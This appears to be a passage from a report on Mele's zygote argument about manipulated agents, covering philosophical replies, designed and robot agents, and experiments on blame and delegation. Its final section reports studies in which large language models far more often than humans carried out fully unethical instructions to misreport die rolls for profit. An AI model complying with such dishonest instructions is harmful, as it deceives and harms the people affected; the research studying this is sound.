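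Mele gives Ernie everything compatibilists usually require for responsibility. Ernie is mentally healthy, reasons reliably, has the information he needs, regularly exercises self-control and has not been coerced. If he has any values he could not shed, they play no part in his doing A. Mele also supposes that Diana planned the rest of Ernie's actions, so that nobody can say he is at least responsible for those.

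A and E could be almost anything; for example, A could be shooting the party leader and E the end of the war. Ernie has never heard of his maker. He thinks about the veto for weeks, considers the alternatives and decides to shoot.

Mele builds what he calls the zygote argument on this story. Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes it in full, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
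2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal human zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Someone might defend the first premise by comparing Ernie to a robot whose designers have programmed its responses. To support the second, Mele imagines another deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary in the normal way and Ernie lives the same life down to the smallest detail. He has no say in either universe about what caused the zygote, what the rest of the world was like or what the laws of nature were. It is hard to see how he could be responsible in one but not the other.

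Mele does not accept the conclusion, because he is undecided whether Ernie is responsible. But he sees no way to reject the second premise, so he advises compatibilists to argue against the first.

### Starting with John and Mary

Fischer takes this advice and begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who live in a deterministic universe. They use contraception, but Mary becomes pregnant anyway, and they call the baby Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie performs an action, A, and meets every condition for responsibility that compatibilists might reasonably set. Fischer is inclined to hold him responsible, and thinks it obvious that the failed contraception is irrelevant to whether he is.

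Fischer then changes the parents' thinking a little at a time. At first they want a baby, then a baby of a very particular kind. Finally, they intend their child to do A thirty years later, and they choose the moment of conception because they believe it will lead to that. Fischer thinks none of these changes affects Ernie's responsibility. If so, we can replace the parents with Diana and still hold Ernie responsible.

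Fischer has another example, which avoids the objection that John and Mary were only hopeful whereas Diana knew what would happen. Mary goes to a fertility centre where zygotes are in short supply. During the night a random-number generator picks her over another patient, and a robot with no thoughts or goals implants the zygote. Everything that follows is determined, including Ernie's doing A. In a second version, Diana sneaks into the centre and implants the same zygote herself, knowing what it will lead to and intending that it should. Nothing else changes, and Fischer cannot see why Ernie's responsibility should change.

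The same comparison also works in reverse, starting from the judgment that Diana's Ernie is not responsible. If it makes no difference who implanted the zygote, then the robot's Ernie is not responsible either. Todd encourages readers to start there. He asks you to think of the last person who seriously harmed you, and to imagine learning that a plan made before they were born had made their action inevitable. Many people feel that they should then stop blaming the person.

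Fischer admits that the argument does not settle where we should start, and he calls the result a dialectical stalemate. He compares it to the dispute between a sceptic, who starts from the possibility that we are brains in vats, and someone who starts from the ordinary things we know. He therefore claims only that people with independent reasons for being compatibilists need not give up their view because of Diana, not that he has shown Ernie to be responsible. This is a fair assessment, but it gives little help to anyone who came to the story undecided.

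### Whether Diana's plan is an excuse

Many people would like to excuse the Ernie whom Diana created but still blame the ordinary one. Some compatibilists reject the second premise because it rules this out.

Robyn Repko Waller accepts that Ernie is not responsible, because Diana had an *effective intention*, meaning that she intended Ernie to do A and intervened in a way that ensured he would. The actions of ordinary people in a deterministic universe also have causes, but nobody designed their zygotes to make them act as they do. Waller thinks Ernie would not be excused if Diana had merely predicted what he would do. She also allows for degrees of blame. If somebody lures you into eating a chocolate bar, you are less to blame for eating it, but still partly to blame, because the plan covers only one action. Diana's plan covers Ernie's whole life, so a compatibilist could say that he is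 not to blame at all.

On this view, whether a made agent is guilty depends partly on what its maker intended. An agent created to shoot the leader has an excuse, while one that was created to negotiate but decided to shoot him lacks that excuse. But the two agents might have the same character and reason the same way before they fire, without knowing what their makers intended. It seems strange that only one of them should be a murderer. We also don't usually think a hired assassin is less guilty because the client's plan succeeded.

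Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, also denies the second premise, but focuses on how Ernie's zygote fits his later circumstances. Over thirty years Ernie will encounter an enormous number of people and situations. Diana can control what he does only if the zygote and these circumstances are, as Schlosser puts it, "made for each other". Mele's comparison of the two universes obscures this by treating the creation of the zygote and Ernie's later life separately.

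To show why the fit matters, Schlosser describes a man, Eduard, whose zygote formed normally. Diana knows that Eduard would make and then break a promise in certain circumstances, and she arranges those circumstances. This does not seem to excuse him, because he is the kind of person who breaks promises. Schlosser calls such circumstances *eliciting*, since they bring out a character that someone already has. Others are *formative*, like much of childhood, or *transformative*, like a crisis in which a person changes and is partly responsible for the change. If Diana arranged all three kinds throughout Eduard's life so that he would act as she wished, Schlosser's intuition is that Eduard, like Ernie, would not be responsible.

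This distinction is useful for judging makers. Someone who puts a finished agent in front of a stubborn politician has only elicited what it was already disposed to do, while someone who also controlled its upbringing has done much more. It is less clear that the distinction excuses the agent. In any deterministic universe, a person's zygote and circumstances determine everything the person does. Ernie's case differs in that somebody wanted this to happen, and Fischer would ask again why that should matter thirty years later.

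Schlosser finds it "truly and utterly incredible" that Diana could control so much by arranging a single cell, although he accepts the story for the sake of argument. Other critics object that determinism by itself does not give anyone Diana's power, because a change to one zygote will settle what a man does decades later only if all the other conditions are right. They add that a maker might have nearly as much control in a slightly indeterministic universe. They conclude that if Ernie has an excuse, it comes from the unusual circumstances that put him in Diana's power. A defender of the argument can reply that the story only has to be possible, because it is meant to highlight that Ernie, like everyone in a deterministic universe, had no say in what ultimately produced him.

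### What the excuse is supposed to be

According to the first premise, Ernie is not responsible "because of" the way his zygote came about, but the premise does not specify what about its origin excuses him. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, distinguishes four possible answers and argues that the zygote argument fails on each.

| What excuses Ernie | Why the argument fails, according to Kearns |
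|---|---|
| Determinism alone | Only people who are already incompatibilists will accept this, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. |
| Diana's manipulation alone | Nobody manipulates ordinary people in this way, and there is no good reason to think that determinism has the same effect. |
| Determinism and manipulation together | Determinism is then not enough by itself, so ordinary people may still be responsible. |
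| One of these, but the premise leaves open which | If manipulation is not essential, Ernie should seem just as unfree when Diana's plan fails, and he does not. |

To test whether manipulation alone is an excuse, Kearns imagines an indeterministic universe in which Diana designs Ernie so that every few seconds he has a small chance of becoming incapacitated. He happens to avoid this and performs every action she planned. Diana has manipulated him, but his actions were not determined. Ernie may not be responsible, because he is in some sense Diana's tool. But that would be a reason to worry about being somebody's tool, and most people in a deterministic universe are not anybody's tool.

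Kearns tests the last answer with deterministic stories in which Diana fails. In one, she miscalculates, and Ernie lives a completely different life from the one she planned. In another, he discovers her plan and rebels against it. His actions are as fully determined as in the original story, but Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would say that this Ernie was not free. So when people judge that the original Ernie is not free, they are probably reacting to the success of Diana's hidden plan.

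If Kearns is right, compatibilists do not have to decide whether Ernie is responsible. He argues only that if Ernie is not responsible, we have no good reason to extend this verdict to everyone else. Fischer instead says that Ernie is responsible, which the philosopher Michael McKenna calls a hard-line reply, and Waller looks for a difference between Ernie and ordinary people, which McKenna calls a soft-line reply.

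Todd replied by removing the words "because of the way his zygote was produced" from the argument, so that we need only agree that Ernie is not responsible and can leave the explanation for later. In a passage that Schlosser quotes, Todd concedes that the manipulation does not make Ernie unfree, but says it "can help us see that something does make the agent unfree". Similarly, a plumber might put dye in a water pipe to reveal a leak that the dye did not cause.

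Schlosser finds it odd that Diana's part of the story should lead us to the verdict that Ernie isn't responsible without helping to make it true. If we accept that her part has no effect on Ernie's responsibility, he thinks we should begin to doubt our reaction to the story. He also argues that Todd begs the question, because determinism is then the only thing left that could excuse Ernie. A plumber who uses dye can dig up the pipe and check, but we have no independent way of checking whether Ernie is free. Todd can say that the rebellious Ernie is equally unfree and that Diana's failure merely hides it, while his opponents can say that we are misled by the case where her plan succeeds.

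This also affects Todd's argument about standing. Diana could not fairly blame Ernie, but her own part in the killing would explain this just as well as his innocence would. To decide between these explanations, we would have to ask whether the leader's widow, who had no part in the killing, could fairly blame him. Fischer would presumably say yes and Todd would say no, so the argument about standing does not settle whether Ernie is responsible.

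### Luck in what one is made to be

Mickelson (2015) argues in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* that the argument's premises show, at most, that freedom and determinism never occur together. They do not establish Mele's original conclusion that determinism rules out freedom, which Mickelson takes to mean that determinism is what takes freedom away. Similarly, nobody on a hospital ward for broken legs can run a race, but their injuries prevent them from running, not their being on the ward.

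Mele has since published a version of the argument with a weaker conclusion, that in a deterministic world no human being who develops from a normal zygote is responsible for anything. Mickelson accepts that this version is valid. She reserves the word "incompatibilism" for the claim that determinism itself rules out responsibility, but this report uses the word more broadly, and in that sense the weaker conclusion still counts against compatibilism. Her objection therefore matters less for whether Ernie is responsible than for why he might not be.

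According to Mickelson, anyone who attributes Ernie's lack of freedom to determinism has to argue that determinism best explains it. She thinks *constitutive luck*, or luck in what sort of being one is, is arguably a better explanation. She takes the idea from Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, according to which people are truly responsible for what they do only if they are the ultimate source of their own nature, which would require creating themselves out of nothing. Nobody can do this, not even a god, whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. Diana's careful design makes it easy to trace Ernie's action back to something he did not choose, but we could do the same for anybody.

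Mickelson says that a full defence of this explanation would take some work, and she presents it as a possibility that incompatibilists have to rule out. The explanation is weak because Strawson's standard is so demanding. We normally blame murderers without asking whether they created themselves, and compatibilists will see no reason to change that. But if constitutive luck does excuse Ernie, it also excuses his maker.

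### Whether an agent needs a past

Fischer returned to the subject when discussing Mele's later book *Manipulated Agents*. He still thinks that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument, and he suggests why people mistakenly find it convincing. He agrees with Mele that an agent's responsibility depends partly on its history, but they disagree about how. Fischer leans towards a positive condition, which requires that certain things did happen, rather than a negative one, which requires that certain things did not happen to the agent, such as somebody secretly replacing its values.

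This may make little difference to Ernie, who has had thirty years to grow up, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that starts work on the day its maker finishes it. Nobody has replaced the agent's values, since it never had any others, so it might satisfy a negative condition. But it has no past in which it could have satisfied a positive one. If it shot the party leader on its first morning, its maker would have a better case for blaming it if Mele is right.

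### Robots and other designed agents

Some philosophers think that being designed is enough to prevent an artificial agent from ever being responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) note that people usually argue against robot responsibility by naming an ability robots lack, and engineers usually reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that the engineers succeed in building robots that are conscious, have emotions and can reflect critically on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because it matters how an agent acquired its abilities and values.

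Hakli and Mäkelä first consider an analogy with groups. They argue that the people who set up an organisation, and so choose its purpose and how it makes decisions, are ultimately responsible for what it does. They admit that the analogy does not fully carry over to robots, because an organisation always acts through its members, whereas a robot can eventually act without anyone controlling it. So they rely instead on Mele's story of Ann and Beth, which Bales also used. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, concludes more firmly that robots, because they are products of engineering, cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

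But Beth already had values for the dean to replace, and a newly built robot has none. Mele considers this difference important. According to Kearns, Mele denies that Diana manipulated Ernie, strictly speaking, because one can manipulate only a person who already exists. Ernie is therefore a better comparison for a robot than Beth, and Mele is undecided about Ernie.

*Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on the ethics of machines, argues against the Design Hypothesis, the claim that being designed prevents an agent from being responsible. It defines designing as intentionally creating or modifying a physical thing so that it has a function. An agent, human or otherwise, counts as designed only if that function also explains a reasonable amount of what the agent does. Someone who alters one gene in a zygote to protect a child against cancer has not designed the child, because resistance to cancer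 explains little of her behaviour. Dogs, which have been selectively bred for centuries, are a borderline case. An agent built to end a war would clearly count as designed.

A related article, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2025, argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. It matches the replies to cases like Ernie's with positions on artificial agents and finds that every reply allows such agents to be responsible, though some replies make responsible agents much harder to design than others do.

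If Fischer's original reply is correct, a maker only has to give the agent the right abilities for it to be responsible, such as the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. If responsibility also requires a certain kind of past, the maker has to let the agent develop before putting it to work. If Waller or Schlosser is right, the maker must leave a good deal of the agent's life unplanned, perhaps by setting only very general aims. This last requirement would frustrate a maker who wanted the agent to take the blame for killing the leader, because by planning the agent's life so that it would kill him, the maker would give the agent an excuse.

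The thesis mostly sets incompatibilists aside, though it suggests that they could accept many of the same conditions. They would also require the agent's choices to be undetermined, in which case nobody could deduce its actions in advance the way Diana did.

### What the case shows about Diana

The zygote argument is about whether Ernie is responsible for shooting the leader. Diana's responsibility is a separate question, and her guilt does not follow from his lack of responsibility, even if the case resembles one in which a poisoner is guilty because an unsuspecting waiter serves the glass. She is probably guilty, but on the grounds that she knew Ernie would kill the leader, wanted what the killing would achieve and could have chosen not to make him. If she had made him to rescue a child from a river instead, he would be no more responsible for what he did, and she would have done nothing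 wrong.

An innocent Ernie would also differ from the mechanisms in the six cases because he understands what killing is and can think about whether it is right. In Semler's terms, he might be a being whose acts can be wrong even though he is not responsible for them. The leader's widow could then say that Ernie had wronged her husband, which Eggert found hard to say of a machine without duties.

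There are four possible combinations of guilt and innocence, and the replies differ over which of them they allow:

| | The made agent is responsible | The made agent is not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker is responsible** | Fischer's reply allows this for Diana and Ernie. | Waller and Schlosser support this verdict on Ernie. Incompatibilists can accept the combination if the maker's own choice was free. |
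| **The maker is not responsible** | Fischer, Waller and Schlosser can all allow this when the maker is blameless, like the John and Mary who wanted no child. | Incompatibilists must accept this if the maker's choices were determined too. Strawson's argument implies it in every case. |

Kearns does not appear in the table because his argument is consistent with either verdict on Ernie.

Incompatibilists have the most trouble holding Diana responsible. If determinism excuses Ernie, it seems to excuse Diana too if her choices were also determined. They might exempt her because she is a goddess and may not have developed from a zygote, but that exemption would not cover a human maker in the same universe. They can hold a human maker responsible for what an innocent agent does only if the maker's choices, unlike the agent's, were undetermined. That could happen if people have free will and build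 machines that do not.

Adding another goddess to the story shows a different difficulty with Waller's view. Suppose Minerva made Diana and planned her whole life so that she would create Ernie and he would kill the leader. Fischer can hold all three responsible. On Waller's view, Minerva's plan seems to excuse Diana for the same reason Diana's plan excuses Ernie, which leaves only Minerva to blame. Yet Diana chose the killing with full knowledge of what she was doing, and many people would still condemn her after hearing about Minerva. Anyone who would condemn her has a reason to condemn Ernie as well, because he too made up his own mind to kill.

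## How people judge and behave when someone else carries out the means

Most people who read a story like Ernie's in a survey hold him responsible for what he does. This does not prove that he is responsible, because most people could be wrong. But the zygote argument starts from the premise that he is not responsible, and many philosophers who accept this premise do so because it seems intuitively right. How many people share this intuition, and what prompts it, are therefore useful to know.

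### Blaming a man whom a goddess made

The most direct evidence comes from Cova's *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*. In his first main study, a goddess, Diane, creates a zygote and implants it in Mary. She knows for certain that it will grow into a man, Bill, who will kill his aunt on his thirtieth birthday to inherit from her early. Bill is as rational as anyone else, thinks for a long time and acts on values he holds deeply. In another version, Diane knows only that all this is very likely. In a control version, Mary conceives Bill with a man named John, and Diane has nothing to do with Bill. Other participants read matching stories in which Bill uses his inheritance to create a homeless shelter.

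Each participant read one story and rated, from −3 to 3, whether it would be fair to hold Bill morally responsible, whether he deserved blame or praise, and whether he deserved punishment or credit. Cova averaged the three ratings. Of the 705 people who finished the survey, he kept the 532 who passed his checks.

| | Diane makes Bill and is certain | Diane makes Bill and is nearly certain | Mary conceives Bill with John |
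|---|---|---|---|
| Bill kills his aunt | 1.90 | 2.23 | 2.73 |
| Bill creates a homeless shelter | 1.66 | 1.87 | 1.82 |

Among those who read that Diane was certain, 88% gave Bill an average rating above zero. They held the murderer somewhat less responsible than people in the control group did, but Diane's part did not significantly affect how they judged the benefactor.

Cova concludes that determinism plays no part in people's reluctance to blame Bill, since the averages for the certain and the nearly certain murder did not differ significantly. This would support Kearns's suspicion that people react to the goddess Diane's plan. But on the question about blame alone, participants blamed Bill significantly less when Diane was certain (1.74) than when she was nearly certain (2.28).

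A second study supports Cova's conclusion better. In it, Cova explained that Diane predicts the future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world, and replaced the murder with a wallet containing $500, which Bill either keeps or returns. In the indeterministic version, Bill had only a 67% chance of doing what he did. Among the 1,111 participants whom Cova kept, it made no significant difference whether Diane had created Bill or whether his action was certain.

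He then surveyed another 255 people, using a story without a goddess. They held Bill slightly more responsible for keeping the wallet (1.25) than people had when Diane made him and knew what he would do (0.85). However, the average was also lower (1.11) when a goddess merely predicted Bill's probable behaviour and left him alone, so some of the difference may come from simply having a goddess in the story.

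Cova's explanation is that people hold someone responsible for actions that come from their "deep self", the values they truly hold, and that people like to think others are good deep down. They easily believe that a man Diane made is truly generous, but less easily that he is truly a murderer. This explains why Diane's part mattered only when Bill did something bad. Cova acknowledges that the explanation fits another result less well. Participants were also less sure that the benefactor's generosity came from his deep self when Diane had made him, yet they gave him just as much credit.

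Mele doubts that untrained people's judgements about such complicated matters carry much weight. He would rather ask people who have thought carefully about free will and are still undecided. But he predicted that some of them would be more inclined to excuse Ernie for a murder than to deny him credit for a donation, much like the pattern Cova found.

These studies provide less evidence about makers than about the agents they make. Cova asked how responsible Bill was, but not how responsible Diane was. His stories also didn't say that she wanted the aunt dead, so the killing is at most a means she foresaw.

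Cova's pilot study, which adapted stories by Chandra Sripada, did include a plan. In one story, Dr Z takes an infant from an orphanage and brings him up to kill a woman called Mrs White. The 391 participants kept in the analysis rated this killer much less responsible (1.29) than the killer in a control story (2.61), although 82% still gave him an average rating above zero. Dr Z's aim might explain the large drop, but so might the killer's childhood of indoctrination.

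### When somebody else wanted the crime

Testing whether the aim matters requires changing it and nothing else, and Phillips and Shaw (2015) came close to this in *Manipulating morality*. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and food stores, causing a food shortage. A group of industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a neighbouring village has a surplus. They raid it, steal the food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government causes the shortage on purpose as part of a plot to start a war, and the workers know nothing about the plot. In the other, it causes the shortage by accident.

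The 78 American adults in the first study blamed the workers less if the government had planned the attack. Their average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35, compared with 5.32 when the shortage was an accident. We would expect this from Waller's view of effective intentions. The result suggests that Fischer's view is further from ordinary judgement than Waller's on this point, but it gives him no reason to think that a hidden intention matters.

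Phillips and Shaw then tested whether it mattered that the workers did exactly what the government wanted. The government always intended an attack on the village of Shaki, but in the version given to some of the 334 participants, the workers attacked Nobi, on the other side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly more for attacking Nobi (4.27) than for attacking Shaki (3.89). This resembles Kearns's claim that Ernie seems freer when Diana's plan fails.

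The comparison is imperfect, however, because the workers had learned from the news that Shaki had spare food but nothing about Nobi. Attacking Nobi may therefore have looked more senseless as well as less planned.

Participants in the same study also did not seem to treat blame as a fixed amount to be shared out, a way of thinking about responsibility that Alex Kaiserman called a fallacy. They blamed the government almost equally in the two versions (6.05 and 6.01), even though they blamed the workers by different amounts.

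Phillips and Shaw think the government's intention changes what people believe about causes. In their last study, 300 participants read one of four stories about manipulation. Those asked whether the manipulator had "made" the other party act agreed more strongly if the manipulation was deliberate (5.27) than if it was accidental (3.51). Others were asked whether the situation had caused the act, and their answers hardly depended on anyone's intention. People seem to think a deliberate manipulator controls others from a distance, even when the pressure on them is the same. But participants rated blame before answering the question about causes, so some may have said the government "made" the workers attack to justify a judgement they had already given.

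An earlier experiment by David Lagnado and Shelley Channon suggests a limit to the effect. In the scenario, a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and calls for an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call and he dies. People did not blame the centre any less when she had given the overdose deliberately. Phillips and Shaw point out that she wanted her husband to die but had not planned for the centre to ignore her.

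If this explanation is right, people would blame an agent less if its maker wanted it to kill the party leader than if its maker only wanted peace. However, nobody in these stories creates the person who commits the crime, so applying the results to created agents is an extrapolation.

### Judging indirect harm alone and side by side

*Dirty work, clean hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) found that participants judged a harm more leniently when the person behind it acted through somebody else, but only under conditions that favoured intuitive judgement, where each participant judged either the direct or the indirect harm. When participants judged both, which favoured reflection, the difference disappeared.

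According to Phillips and Shaw, the leniency persisted even when the person behind the harm knew what the intermediary would do and had involved the intermediary for that reason, so ignorance does not fully explain it. The dinner host likewise seats a rival beside a guest with a knife, knowing and intending that the guest will stab the rival. People who heard only the host's story might judge him too leniently, and might correct themselves after comparing him with a man who stabs his rival himself.

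Comparing the two cases makes it obvious that the aim and the harm are the same, and that the only difference is whether the person acts directly or through an agent. This gives some support for holding makers fully responsible, though an opponent could say that this difference is exactly what matters. In practice, people usually hear about one case at a time, so a maker who works through an agent can expect more leniency from the public than it would show after thinking about it.

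*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) points out that people who carry out someone else's goal still have to think about where, when and how to achieve it, and that they cause the result directly. This helps explain why people blame them. A created agent does the same when it chooses its own means. But if it is only a mechanism, there is no one else to bear whatever blame people take off its maker.

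### Passing on an unfair decision

Because ratings cost participants nothing, economists have studied delegation with real money, usually in versions of the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with others who have no say. These games can measure whom people will pay to punish and how selfishly people behave when they have someone to act for them. The delegates are existing people or occasionally dice, so no player creates a moral agent, and the harm is small.

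Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a dictator, a delegate and two receivers. The dictator could choose between two ways of allocating points, worth three Swiss francs each, or hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse. One option gave everybody 5 points, and the other gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

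In one variant, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. In another, the dictator could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. The main and restricted versions each had 144 participants, and the die version had 132.

| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the delegate |
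|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The die chose the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 (this player had no choice to make) |
| The delegate chose the unfair split, and the dictator could only have been fair or delegated | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to a person reduced dictators' punishment for an unfair split by about two-thirds. Delegating to the die reduced it by about a third, from the 4.64 points that receivers in that version took from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves. So people treated a mechanism and a chooser differently, as they should if an agent's choice limits its maker's responsibility. But on that view, the only reason to punish a dictator less for rolling a die is that the dictator made the unfair split possible without ensuring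 it.

Receivers also punished the same decision differently depending on how it turned out. A dictator who delegated lost 1.31 points if the delegate was unfair and 0.24 if the delegate was fair, though the dictator could not have known which would happen. This is a mistake if blame should depend on what a person chose and knew.

Many dictators seem to have delegated to escape punishment. The share who delegated was 17% when receivers could not punish and 56% when they could. Delegating also earned dictators more, with an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When 96 other students played the game ten times, receivers did not learn to punish delegating dictators more, and dictators delegated more often as they gained experience.

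Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula for predicting who gets punished. Let p be the chance of an unfair split before anybody has acted, and q the chance that a delegate will choose it. If the dictator delegates, the delegate is unfair and q is greater than p, the dictator's share of the responsibility is

(q − p) ÷ (1 − p),

and the delegate's share is (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p). Each player answers for how much they raised the chance of the outcome.

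In the main version of the game, p was about 0.39 and q was 0.40, which makes the dictator's share only about 2%, but receivers directed about a quarter of the punishment of these two players at the dictator. Receivers had to guess the chances, so their estimates may have been different. They may also have blamed dictators for choosing not to be fair when they could have been. Even so, the formula explained punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions.

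If a maker creates an agent that is certain to kill the leader, q is 1 and the formula gives the maker 100% of the responsibility. That leaves none for the agent, even if it understands murder and could have refused. So the formula would be a poor account of guilt, even if it predicts punishment well. It divides responsibility into shares, and so did the game, because a receiver who took all seven points from the delegate could take none from the dictator. The participants who rated the government and the workers separately did not have this limit.

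Lucas Coffman found that observers in a game punished people less for acting through an intermediary, even one who had no choice. In the game, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, a dictator could keep $10 from a recipient directly, or take $10 from an intermediary who then had nothing to share with the recipient. The observer could punish only the dictator, and punished the second method less. Courts, by contrast, don't punish a poisoner less for working through an innocent agent.

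### Hiring people to be selfish

People also delegate for reasons other than fear of punishment. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. In Bartling and Fischbacher's summary of the explanation, the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders.

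A principal who hires repeatedly can also look for agents who share very little, and so get a selfish decision without anyone having to ask for one. This is close to picking a killer from a list of possible agents, except that these agents already existed and wanted the work.

Delegation does not always make people less generous. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose whether to divide money themselves or let an agent do it. Those who divided it themselves gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the principals who most wanted the money did not trust an agent to keep it for them. Whether delegation leads to worse treatment seems to depend on who chooses to delegate and on what agents expect to gain by pleasing them.

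### Giving a machine a goal

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who had a machine act for them when cheating could earn them more money. Their 13 studies had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025). In the basic task, people earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them. They instructed the machine by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

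Nearly everyone who reported their own rolls was honest, and so were most people who wrote explicit rules. Only a small minority stayed honest when all they had to do was set a goal. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that giving people less explicit ways to instruct a machine, such as setting a goal, increased cheating whether delegating was optional or required. The increase therefore cannot be due only to dishonest people choosing to use machines.

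Many participants who set a goal did not leave the means open, even though they never mentioned cheating. The die had already landed, so the machine could earn more only by misreporting it, and anyone who thought about this for a moment would have foreseen the lie. These participants are more like the makers who would answer "don't tell me" if the agent asked whether its instructions included killing. The experiment suggests that such makers may be common, at least when the wrong is small, and that people who would not write "report a six whatever the die shows" will readily ask for profit.

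It does not show that makers who set a goal always expect the worst. An agent told to end a war can choose from thousands of methods, most of them harmless, and its maker might not foresee which one it will use. People's choices about a few coins also reveal little about how many of them would let a machine kill.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with large language models. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. A human agent may refuse such an instruction, which protects the victim even if the principal has no scruples. Principals in the goal-setting studies were less restrained because they did not have to name the lie, and a compliant machine also removes the chance that the agent will refuse.

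Adding a prohibition made the models comply less often. The prohibitions that worked forbade the particular kind of cheating in the task, and even they usually did not stop it completely. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may refuse more or less often. But a maker can forbid a particular kind of misconduct only after thinking of it, and Yudkowsky's wisher had the same difficulty with the gas main and the window.
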